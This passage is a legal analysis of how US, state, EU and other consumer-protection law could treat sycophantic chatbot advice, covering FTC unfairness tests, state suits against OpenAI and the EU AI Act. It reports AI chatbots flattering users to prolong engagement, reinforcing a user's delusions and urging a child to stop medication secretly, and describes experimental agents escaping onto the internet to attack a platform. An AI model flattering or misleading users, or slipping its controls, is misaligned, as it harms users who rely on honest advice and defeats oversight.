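This reasoning would help the FTC less as people learned about flattery. The April 2025 update received wide publicity, and frequent users already seem to discount some praise, so a court might conclude that a reasonable adult now knows to be sceptical. The FTC could cite the experiment on warning labels, in which people who knew about the flattery were still swayed by it. But a court might say that a person who follows the advice despite a clear warning has made a free and informed choice. The cancer example may be an exception, because the FTC banned those advertisements instead of relying on fuller disclosure. However, according to the Unfairness Statement, the agency uses this power only against practices that come close to coercion and cause significant injury.

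Users can also seek a second opinion. The Unfairness Statement says that consumers could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts, but that this may cost too much to be practical. That depends on how much money is at stake. An accountant could review the café plan for a small fraction of $40,000, so a court might well say that the user should have hired one, but nobody would pay an accountant to prevent a $40 loss. The FTC may therefore find it easier to prove that users could not reasonably avoid small losses than large ones, provided that the small losses add up.

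A company might offer a setting that makes the chatbot more critical and argue that users who wanted candour could have turned it on. Truth on the Market's *FTC v Amazon* (2016) made a similar argument for Amazon, calling Kindle FreeTime, an optional parental control introduced in 2012, a reasonable answer to a problem that affected only a small share of customers. Ferguson likewise argued that parents could prevent excessive spending in *Genshin Impact* by using phones' parental controls or withholding their credit card.

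Parents know their children might spend money, but users who take praise for an honest assessment have no reason to look for a setting that would remove it. A critical mode would help the company more if the chatbot offered it at the start of any conversation about a major decision and tests showed that it worked. A more candid rival would be a good defence only if ordinary users could tell that it was more candid.

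Courts also consider whether consumers can limit the damage afterwards. In *Neovi*, the company argued that victims could contact their banks, but the court noted that some had probably never noticed the withdrawals and that others had to spend time and money getting their money back. The user in the quarrel example might still apologise to the sister, but the café user is unlikely to recover savings already spent on rent and equipment.

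### Benefits and the cost of a fix

The FTC must consider a practice's benefits as well as its harm. People enjoy encouragement, and some may finish a project or get through a bad week because of it. Under the Unfairness Statement, the FTC also considers the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork, limits on the flow of information, and weaker incentives to innovate.

A company could claim credit only for the benefits that users would lose if it made its chatbot more candid. In the Amazon case, the company argued that customers preferred a seamless experience without password prompts. The court accepted this for the sake of argument, but saw no conflict between a smooth experience and asking for consent. In *Neovi*, an expert testified that large banks already offered similar services more cheaply and securely, so consumers would lose little without Qchex.

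More candid chatbots might still give users much of the same comfort, as they did with the longer instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, but a clumsier remedy could leave distressed users worse off. More candour would also sometimes discourage people from plans that would have succeeded. The FTC would need to count those lost opportunities too, because the Unfairness Statement requires it to consider a practice's net effects.

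In the invented example, the harm is 40 cents per conversation at the higher rate and four cents at the lower one. If the comfort users would lose without flattery were worth ten cents per conversation to them, the flattery would fail the test at the higher rate and pass at the lower one. Researchers could estimate that value by explaining the difference between a flattering chatbot and a candid one, then asking people how much more they would pay for the flattering one. Without the explanation, people might mistake praise for good advice and overvalue the flattering version.

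More frequent use mainly benefits the company. It could count as a benefit to consumers if they came back because the service gave them something of value, or if the revenue kept the service free. The fact that people came back more often would not by itself prove either.

### Where the analogy with unwanted purchases fails

The Epic settlement included a second case, about purchases. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite*'s confusing buttons led players to incur charges with a single press, and that children could buy items without their parents' involvement. Epic agreed to pay $245 million. According to another FTC post, the company had hidden a button under the "Settings" tab and locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies. Kelley Drye's *Two Epic Cases from the FTC* notes that both cases relied on theories of unfairness and the idea of dark patterns.

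In a post on chatbots and consumer trust, FTC staff expressed concern about companies that steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions, including about money and health. They compared this to designs that trick people into in-game purchases, and wrote that manipulation can be unfair if it leads people to act against their own goals. The café user wants a profitable business, so encouraging them to invest in a failing one could meet that description.

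But a person who presses the wrong button, or whose child buys something, hasn't agreed to the charge, whereas the café user considers the investment and intends to make it. An unauthorised charge injures the customer immediately, while a bad business decision injures the user only if the business loses money. Amazon's and Epic's records also showed each charge, but the café user's savings would go to a landlord and suppliers whom the chatbot company might never hear of.

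The remedy in Amazon's case was also simpler, because Amazon could ask for a password before billing and anyone could verify that it had. A company can't make advice candid by adding one step, because someone has to decide which omissions matter and how bluntly to mention them. The closest equivalent would be a narrow rule, such as requiring the chatbot to mention any major cost missing from a budget.

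The Amazon ruling is more useful on complaints. Carrier Management (2016) reports that the judge found substantial injury in the millions of dollars billed to customers who had no way to consent, the thousands of complaints, and the time customers spent seeking refunds. Amazon pointed to its generous refunds, but the court said this "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", since many customers probably never knew they had bought anything. The FTC could use the same reasoning against a chatbot company that pointed to how few of its users had complained, but it would still need other evidence of harm.

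Epic's chat settings are a closer parallel to flattery than its purchase buttons, because the harm came from how a free feature normally worked. Wilson supported the case because she had reason to believe that Epic knew of a substantial risk and "did not take simple steps to address" it. Next TV's *Epic Games Pays Epic Fine for Fortnite-Related Privacy Violations* quotes the FTC's allegation that employees had urged the company as early as 2017 to make voice chat optional. Holyoak, another FTC commissioner, says the company's leadership resisted such requests. OpenAI similarly launched its April 2025 update even though its testers were uneasy.

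The Epic case is only partly comparable to flattering chatbot advice, because Epic could switch off chat by default and the victims were children facing threats from strangers. Epic also settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's theory was right.

### State tests and the "abusive" standard

States with laws modelled on Section 5 commonly follow federal decisions, as McKeown notes, but some use broader tests. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court kept the three criteria from 1964, which are whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury. A practice can be unfair because it meets one criterion to a high degree or all three to a lesser degree.

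Under that approach, an enforcer might win without estimating losses precisely if it could prove that a company knew its chatbot was praising patients for stopping treatment and did nothing. According to the Unfairness Statement, the FTC had never relied on the ethical criterion alone and would not in future, because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. That connection is less obvious for flattery, since a company might knowingly exploit lonely users and cause only emotional harm.

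Other states ban unconscionable conduct. The Texas consumer protection statute defines this as taking advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". A company that deliberately flattered inexperienced investors might meet that standard, but accidental flattery probably would not. The statute defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease, so a user of a free chatbot might not qualify. Gillis and colleagues report that 21 states exempt insurance companies from their consumer protection laws and seven exempt most lenders, so those businesses' chatbots could be exempt too.

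In consumer finance, the federal Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests.

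This definition does not require proof that the injury was substantial or that the consumer could not have avoided it. The part about reliance fits flattering advice especially well. Suppose a bank promotes its chatbot as a personal money coach, and the chatbot approves every loan customers consider taking from the bank. Customers could reasonably think the chatbot was acting in their interests, and the bank would profit from their mistake. An enforcer could argue that the bank was taking unreasonable advantage of their reliance, without calculating how much each borrower lost.

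The Act covers financial products and services for personal, family or household use, including some financial advice. It might therefore apply to a general-purpose chatbot that advises a family on its debts. It probably would not cover advice about opening a café, which is a business purpose. New York's December 2025 law goes further by letting the state's attorney general challenge abusive practices outside finance.

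### The four example conversations

The medication example is the strongest case for unfairness. Stopping a prescribed drug can endanger a patient's health, and the FTC could act on a significant risk before anyone was hurt. The company would argue that the user had already decided to stop and could have called the doctor. But the chatbot's praise made that call seem unnecessary, and some patients may be too ill to judge the advice well. Suggesting a conversation with the doctor would cost the company almost nothing, and the reply could still be kind. The FTC would still need to show that the chatbot regularly responded this way. It might also have to defer to another agency, since the Unfairness Statement says that FTC action may not be appropriate where a different agency has primary responsibility for a health risk.

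The café case involves the clearest type of injury but is harder to win. The enforcer would have to show that flattering advice changes enough investment decisions to cause the chatbot's users substantial losses overall. The company would argue that someone risking $40,000 could have noticed the missing rent or paid an accountant to review the plan. The enforcer's best reply would be that the chatbot offered to assess the plan and gave the user no reason to seek another opinion. The third part of the test would favour the enforcer, because the chatbot could have mentioned the rent and still encouraged the user.

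In the quarrel example, the loss is mainly emotional, so a federal case would probably fail at the first step. The sister's loss might be relevant, because the court in *Neovi* treated victims as injured consumers even though many of them had never used Qchex, but her loss is emotional too. A case might do better in a state that considers whether conduct is oppressive or unethical if the company had knowingly trained its chatbot to isolate users from their families, but nothing in the example suggests that it had.

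The poem causes no injury that counts under the test. The user loses no money and faces no danger, and the friend receives a clumsy birthday poem. The rule about small harms to many people would not help an enforcer, because each person must still suffer a small harm of a kind that counts.

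## What attorneys general and the FTC have done so far

State attorneys general have accused chatbot companies of flattering their users, but mostly in documents about children, suicide, violence and bad medical advice. They usually treat flattery as one cause of those harms rather than as a wrong in itself. The FTC's inquiries have even less to do with flattery.

### The letter of December 2025

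In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The companies included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity AI and xAI, as well as some best known for companion chatbots, such as Character Technologies and Replika. According to *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025), a press release from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the attorneys general asked the companies to arrange meetings and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

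The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", especially through overly flattering or agreeable replies. The definition also covers validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". Most of that list comes from OpenAI's own account of the update it withdrew in April 2025, so OpenAI could hardly dispute it. But OpenAI was describing a mistake. In an accusation, the words "not intended" could seem to excuse a company that made its chatbot flatter people on purpose. The attorneys general would probably reply that the list only gives examples.

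A "delusional" output is one that is false or likely to mislead, including one in which a chatbot presents itself as a person. The term describes the reply, not the user's state of mind, and it covers even simple errors such as a wrong date. The attorneys general nearly always mention delusional and flattering outputs together, so it is often unclear which of their complaints concern flattery.

The attorneys general link these outputs to several deaths, domestic violence, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. Their footnotes cite mostly news reports, which can show that such harms occurred but not how often. They quote one reply, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'", which sounds like reassurance for a user who doubts their own sanity. In another example, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from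 their parents. That is worse than the example in which an adult has already decided to stop taking medication.

The letter also calls sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy", and cites DarkBench. DarkBench counts sycophancy as a dark pattern but does not measure any effect on users' autonomy. The attorneys general cite Sharma and colleagues for the claim that preference training encourages answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. This overstates the study's findings, because raters also tended to choose truthful answers.

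The attorneys general say they are concerned that the companies are breaking state laws on product warnings, defective products, unfair or deceptive practices and children's online privacy "by allowing widespread sycophantic and delusional GenAI outputs". They do not explain how flattery would break any of these laws. They are more specific about children and crime, naming Maryland and Vermont laws on online services for children and pointing out that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime.

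The letter makes 16 demands, which include independent audits. The table lists some of the others that bear on flattery.

| Demand | How it might work in practice |
|---|---|
| Test models for harmful sycophancy before release | Feasible, but benchmarks measure different things |
| Recall a model that keeps producing dangerous outputs | Feasible, since OpenAI restored an earlier version in about a day |
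| Keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type | Probably weak, since a warning about flattery barely changed people's views in an experiment |
| Notify users who received harmful outputs | Difficult, because graders often disagree about which replies are flattering |
| Publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy | Likely to miss most cases, because many users don't notice |
| Separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety | Difficult when the same user trial informs both |

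The letter is a request, and a company would not break any law by ignoring it. Its main legal value is as evidence of notice. After December 2025, none of the 13 companies could easily claim not to know that regulators considered flattery a danger.

The attorneys general also had a political reason to write. Inside Investigator, a news site, reported that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that same week, with an exception for child safety protections. The exception may give states another reason to build their cases around children. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, told the site he expected his colleagues to keep filling an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

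By June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the coalition's concerns seriously.

### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Attorney General's Office names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants in its 83-page *Complaint* (2026). Much of it concerns teenagers, suicides, two shootings or killings at Florida universities, and OpenAI's safety testing, but it also describes flattery in detail.

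Florida describes sycophancy as a design feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to draw users into longer conversations. The state alleges that OpenAI profits from those conversations because they give it training data and lead some users to buy subscriptions.

The main example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school and began chatting to ChatGPT about mathematics. Florida says ChatGPT told him for weeks that he was close to a historic discovery. It also told him he would need the paid version to develop his theory, and he upgraded immediately. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him the work was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

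This is the closest parallel to the café in any of these cases. An adult brought a project to a chatbot, which overpraised it, and he paid for a subscription as a result. The subscription cost far less than $40,000, but a court can measure the loss, and OpenAI received the money.

Some of Florida's best evidence of flattering advice is elsewhere in the complaint, in a passage about children. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, tested how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers with bad ideas. The chatbots supported a plan to drop out of high school 40% of the time, and a depressed girl's proposal to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact 90% of the time. These were simulated conversations with several chatbots, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT does this with real users.

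Other parts of Florida's account are weaker. The state cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio can't show flattery without data on how often "yes" was the right answer. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in 2023, so it predates 2025, and it may have entered partly by accident through training data. Florida will need records or testimony to prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people for profit.

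Florida also relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and says that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, was using GPT-4o. But that admission was about an update OpenAI released on 24 April 2025. By Florida's account, Raine died on the day of a public interview with Altman, and the recording it cites appeared on 15 April, so he died before the update. To connect flattery to his death, Florida would need evidence about the earlier versions he used, such as his chat logs.

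Florida does not mention OpenAI's account of the April 2025 launch, which may be the state's most useful evidence. In that account, OpenAI says that its testers were uneasy before the launch and that it had no tests for sycophancy. Florida's allegations about rushed testing concern the original launch of GPT-4o a year earlier, when OpenAI allegedly cut months of safety tests to one week to release the model a day before a rival Google product.

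None of the ten legal counts mentions flattery by name, although each incorporates all the factual allegations. The table shows which counts could cover flattery.

| Count | Main allegation | Where flattery could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices | OpenAI offers a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks | As a feature that promotes "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" |
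| Unconscionable practices | Users must accept OpenAI's terms without a fair chance to understand the product | In the same way |
| Deceptive practices | OpenAI misrepresents ChatGPT's safety, abilities, testing and human qualities | As a reason why ChatGPT is unsafe or inaccurate |
| Unfair use of children's data | OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without parental consent | Nowhere |
| Negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn | OpenAI released a product that it knew or should have known was dangerous | As a dangerous design choice or an undisclosed risk |
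| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI says that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | As a reason why it is unsafe for them |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harms public health in Florida | Through the other counts |

Florida's deception count is narrower than the argument from candour. Florida quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and describes an advertisement in which ChatGPT helps a family tamale business with tasks such as setting prices. It argues that these claims are false because ChatGPT often makes mistakes, not because OpenAI promised honest assessments and supplied flattery. Under this theory, a café owner who saw the advertisement could complain that ChatGPT had made an error, such as overlooking the rent.

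Florida's unfairness claim relies on both the federal three-part test and the broader state test, under which immoral or unscrupulous conduct can count as unfair. It says users can't reasonably avoid the dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about them. OpenAI could point to the two explanations of flattery it published in 2025. Florida could answer that few users read them and that neither appears next to the chatbot's replies.

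Florida wants damages, repayment to consumers, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the Florida statute, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The December letter, which Florida's attorney general signed, may therefore help show wilfulness. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

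The injunction Florida requests is less specific. It would bar OpenAI from continuing the unlawful practices, misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, or failing to warn of them. It also sets out detailed rules for children's data but includes none on sycophancy, so even if Florida won on every count, the parties could still disagree about how candid ChatGPT must be.

### The eight suits of October 2026

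On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under state consumer protection laws, which usually allow civil penalties. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then abused their trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence.

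Under this theory, the states need to show that flattery made users more likely to believe or follow something harmful, but they don't have to prove that flattery is unlawful by itself. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give some support to the first half of the argument, since participants trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one. The second half would depend on evidence about particular conversations and what users did afterwards.

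Flattery is only part of Iowa's suit against OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. But *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users or restrict minors' access, despite reports of false medical advice and encouragement of violence and self-harm. Iowa cites private suits by parents whose children died.

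Arizona's case includes a privacy complaint that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, Levy reports. The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, and the alleged deception is about ChatGPT's safety. States have also raised computer security, according to the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

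Altman had said, as Opsahl reports, that society should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. At the states' announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, responded that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Under the federal unfairness test, the general benefits of chatbots would not excuse flattery that a company could remove without losing those benefits.

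OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026 with stricter safeguards. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". According to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and they average less than 15 minutes a day.

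The reply is mostly about children, as are many of the accusations. Age checks and parental controls would not protect an adult whose chatbot praises a bad business plan. The average also does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

### California, Kentucky and other suits

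In mid-November 2026 California sued OpenAI in a case about security rather than flattering advice. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office describes how experimental OpenAI agents reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and it wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order that OpenAI remove the danger.

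California says that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, while it ignored warning signs and failed to follow its own policies. An enforcer could make a similar argument in a case about flattery, because OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch. The enforcer would need launch records showing that the company found serious sycophancy and released the model anyway.

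Such records may be hard to get. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas about a cyberattack with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI may dispute this. If a state can't quickly obtain those records, it may also struggle to find out why a company gave more weight to users' approval. Paired tests would be useful because an enforcer can run them without the company's help.

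Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, before any state sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes that complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection, privacy and child safety laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 and that the company faces dozens of private suits.

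### The FTC's inquiries

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots affect children, as Bloomberg Government notes. The agency ordered companies to submit reports, focusing on chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm. The inquiry is not specifically about sycophancy, but the answers could show whether the companies reward agreeable replies.

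The FTC's 2026 investigation could lead to a case, but flattery is not among its reported subjects. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the FTC confirmed the subpoenas in October, as part of an investigation that began in the summer into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

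Documents about safeguards might include sycophancy test results. The FTC could also use Section 5 to ask about flattery directly. Its draft statement on accuracy suggests the agency would be interested in undisclosed training objectives, although it wrote the draft with political bias in mind.

### What these actions establish as precedent

A complaint contains one side's allegations and sets no precedent, even when a state files it. A ruling that let Florida's case proceed would mean only that the alleged facts, if true, could violate Florida law. Courts elsewhere could find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it, especially where their own statutes define unfairness more narrowly.

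A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, but it can still influence others. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that the new safety measures did not apply to the rest of the industry, but that Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. If OpenAI settled and agreed to test every model for sycophancy before release, it would also have reason to want its rivals to do the same.

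The Meta settlement shows that consumer protection claims about a product's design can produce large payments and real changes, but not that a court would accept the same claims about flattery. The case was about children and addiction, and attorneys general have focused on similar subjects in their actions against chatbot companies.

Of the four example conversations, the one about medication is most like the cases states have brought, because dangerous medical advice is among their main allegations. The conversation about the quarrel partly resembles their claims that chatbots replace or damage users' relationships. The one about the poem resembles none of the states' allegations. In a case about the café, an enforcer could borrow Florida's account of Allan Brooks, but would have to add the argument Florida left out, that the company led him to expect an honest opinion.

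## How European, British and Australian law would treat it

In the European Union, an authority can ban an unfair sales practice without proving that anyone lost money. It must show that the practice would probably lead consumers to make a "transactional decision" (roughly, a decision about buying or keeping a product) that they would not otherwise have made. The rule comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has written into its own law. British law closely follows the directive, while Australia relies mainly on a broad ban on misleading conduct.

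### The European test in three questions

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes the current law as a general safety net against unfair practices. It applies before, during and after a transaction, and it binds companies outside the EU that target consumers there. To apply it to a chatbot, an authority would work through three questions:

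1. Is this a commercial practice towards a consumer?
2. Does the practice mislead, put undue pressure on people, or fall below the standard of professional diligence?
3. Would it be likely to change a transactional decision by the average consumer, or by the average member of a vulnerable group?

A consumer is someone acting outside their trade or profession, so the café user might not qualify. In *Benincasa* (1997), the EU Court of Justice held that a man who signed a franchise contract for a shop he had not yet opened was not a consumer under the EU's rules on jurisdiction. If a court took the same view of the directive, a person who subscribed to a chatbot mainly to plan a business would have no protection under it. Someone who subscribed for everyday use and asked about the café once would have a better claim.

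A commercial practice is any conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, including a service. Advertising that promises frank advice clearly qualifies. Whether the advice itself qualifies is less certain, because a company could say that a bad answer is a defect in the product and not a way of selling it. An authority would do better to challenge the company's decision to reward answers that bring users back, since that is a choice about how to supply and promote the service.

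The authority might not have to prove a pattern of misleading statements. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for a subscription, and the Court of Justice held that this single mistake could be a misleading commercial practice. But the mistake was about the customer's contract with the company, whereas praise for a birthday poem gives the user no information about the chatbot. The ruling therefore helps the authority most when a chatbot misdescribes itself, for instance by assuring the café user that its verdict is impartial.

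The ban on misleading practices resembles American deception law. It covers false statements about a product's main characteristics and the omission of information the average consumer needs. The argument about candour would therefore be much the same as one made to the FTC.

Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith. A company that had measured its chatbot's flattery but didn't use an effective remedy might fall short. It could answer that its competitors' chatbots flatter people too, although a widespread practice isn't necessarily an honest one. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends a stricter standard of "digital professional diligence", under which exploiting users' digital vulnerability would be a breach. It also recommends making companies prove that their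 designs don't do this, which would matter a great deal for flattery because the companies hold most of the evidence.

*Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive already bans "hyper-engaging" interfaces, which use data analysis and behavioural traits to make people spend more time on a service. It offers two legal grounds, undue influence and the general test based on professional diligence. Undue influence is a poor fit for flattery because the directive defines it as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, and the café user felt none. The general test is more promising because it doesn't require pressure.

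### Whether a quarrel can involve a transactional decision

Under the directive, transactional decisions include whether and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product. Cutting off a sister is not such a decision. If only the user's actions towards the sister counted, a claim based on the quarrel example would fail, as it probably would in the United States.

But the user also decides whether to keep using the chatbot. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission took the view that continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, can be a transactional decision. Article 3(3) of its new proposal would write this into law, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They describe the article as consolidating an existing interpretation. An authority could therefore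 try the argument now, although the guidance does not bind courts.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more inclined to use a chatbot again after it flattered them. An American enforcer could do little with that finding, because wanting to return is not an injury. A European authority could use it as evidence that flattery affects a transactional decision, but would still have to show that the practice was misleading or careless, because people also return to good products.

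Oddly, the authority could act because the user returned to the chatbot, but the lost relationship with the sister would not bear directly on the case. The authority could also act over the poem if false praise persuaded the user to keep a subscription for writing help.

Investing $40,000 in a café is not a decision about the chatbot either. The lease and equipment are purchases, but the user will make them from other businesses and for commercial use. The medication user may stop buying a drug, but the chatbot company doesn't sell it. A court could read the directive broadly enough to include decisions about other companies' products. A cautious authority would instead rely on users' decisions to subscribe to the chatbot and keep using it.

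### Cognitive bias and the average consumer

The directive's average consumer is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024). A chatbot company would argue that such a person is sceptical of a machine's compliments.

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer has to be. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (Emiliou, 2024), written to advise the court, describes how an Italian lender sold loans together with unrelated insurance and had borrowers sign both contracts with no time in between. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive because borrowers could easily think that the loan depended on the insurance. Hinrichs explains in a note on the case that an Italian court then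 asked whether the average consumer should be more than the perfectly rational actor of traditional economics.

According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the court held that authorities may take cognitive biases into account, and that even a reasonably well-informed person's decision can be distorted. But the risk of bias alone does not necessarily amount to material distortion. The court also declined to treat selling loans and insurance together as unfair in all circumstances.

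An authority challenging chatbot flattery could start with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people regarded flattering chatbots as unbiased. After *Compass Banca*, it would also need evidence that this mistake changes what people decide. The company would reply with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people seemed to discount the flattery.

The authority might not need to argue about bias. In Batista and Griffiths' analysis, the overconfident user reasons correctly but doesn't know that the chatbot picks examples to suit the user's guess. A well-informed and circumspect consumer would make the same mistake, so the case would be an ordinary one about a misleading omission.

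Vulnerable groups get more protection. If a practice is likely to distort the decisions of only an identifiable group, and the company could reasonably foresee this, the authority judges the practice from the standpoint of an average member of that group. The directive recognises vulnerability due to mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Patients with a psychiatric illness who ask whether to stop their medication would qualify, but a healthy person who has just quarrelled with a sister probably would not.

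### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act also prohibits some manipulative systems outright, whether or not anyone buys anything. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. To prove a breach, an authority would have to show all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
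- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It does not list grief or loneliness. The maximum fine for either breach is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

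A company would focus on the word "purposefully" and deny that it meant to manipulate anyone. Under the act, an effect on behaviour is enough even if the company did not intend it, but the technique itself must still be manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 make that defence harder because they recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its developer intending it, for example when such techniques score well in training on human feedback. That is close to the standard explanation of sycophancy. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Ordinary encouragement would usually count as lawful persuasion.

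The requirement of significant harm excludes the poem and most everyday flattery. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its severity, duration and reversibility are relevant. The medication example could meet this threshold if the drug was important. The café's $40,000 could too, and it would not matter whether the user is a consumer, because the ban protects people generally. Harm to a third person also counts, so the sister's distress could be relevant, although an authority would need evidence of serious psychological harm and not just sadness.

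No other part of the act does much about flattery in ordinary chatbots. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the obligations for these chatbots as minimal. The main one is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, which made no detectable difference in Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. It is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

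Published analyses of the proposal describe no specific rule on sycophancy, but it covers some chatbot features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, explains that Article 17 lists "certain AI interactions", alongside autoplay and endless scrolling, as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian report on a leaked draft, mentions specific provisions on AI chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships. A companion app that begged its user to stay would be a much clearer target than a general-purpose chatbot that overpraised a business plan. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and a parallel one on children are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

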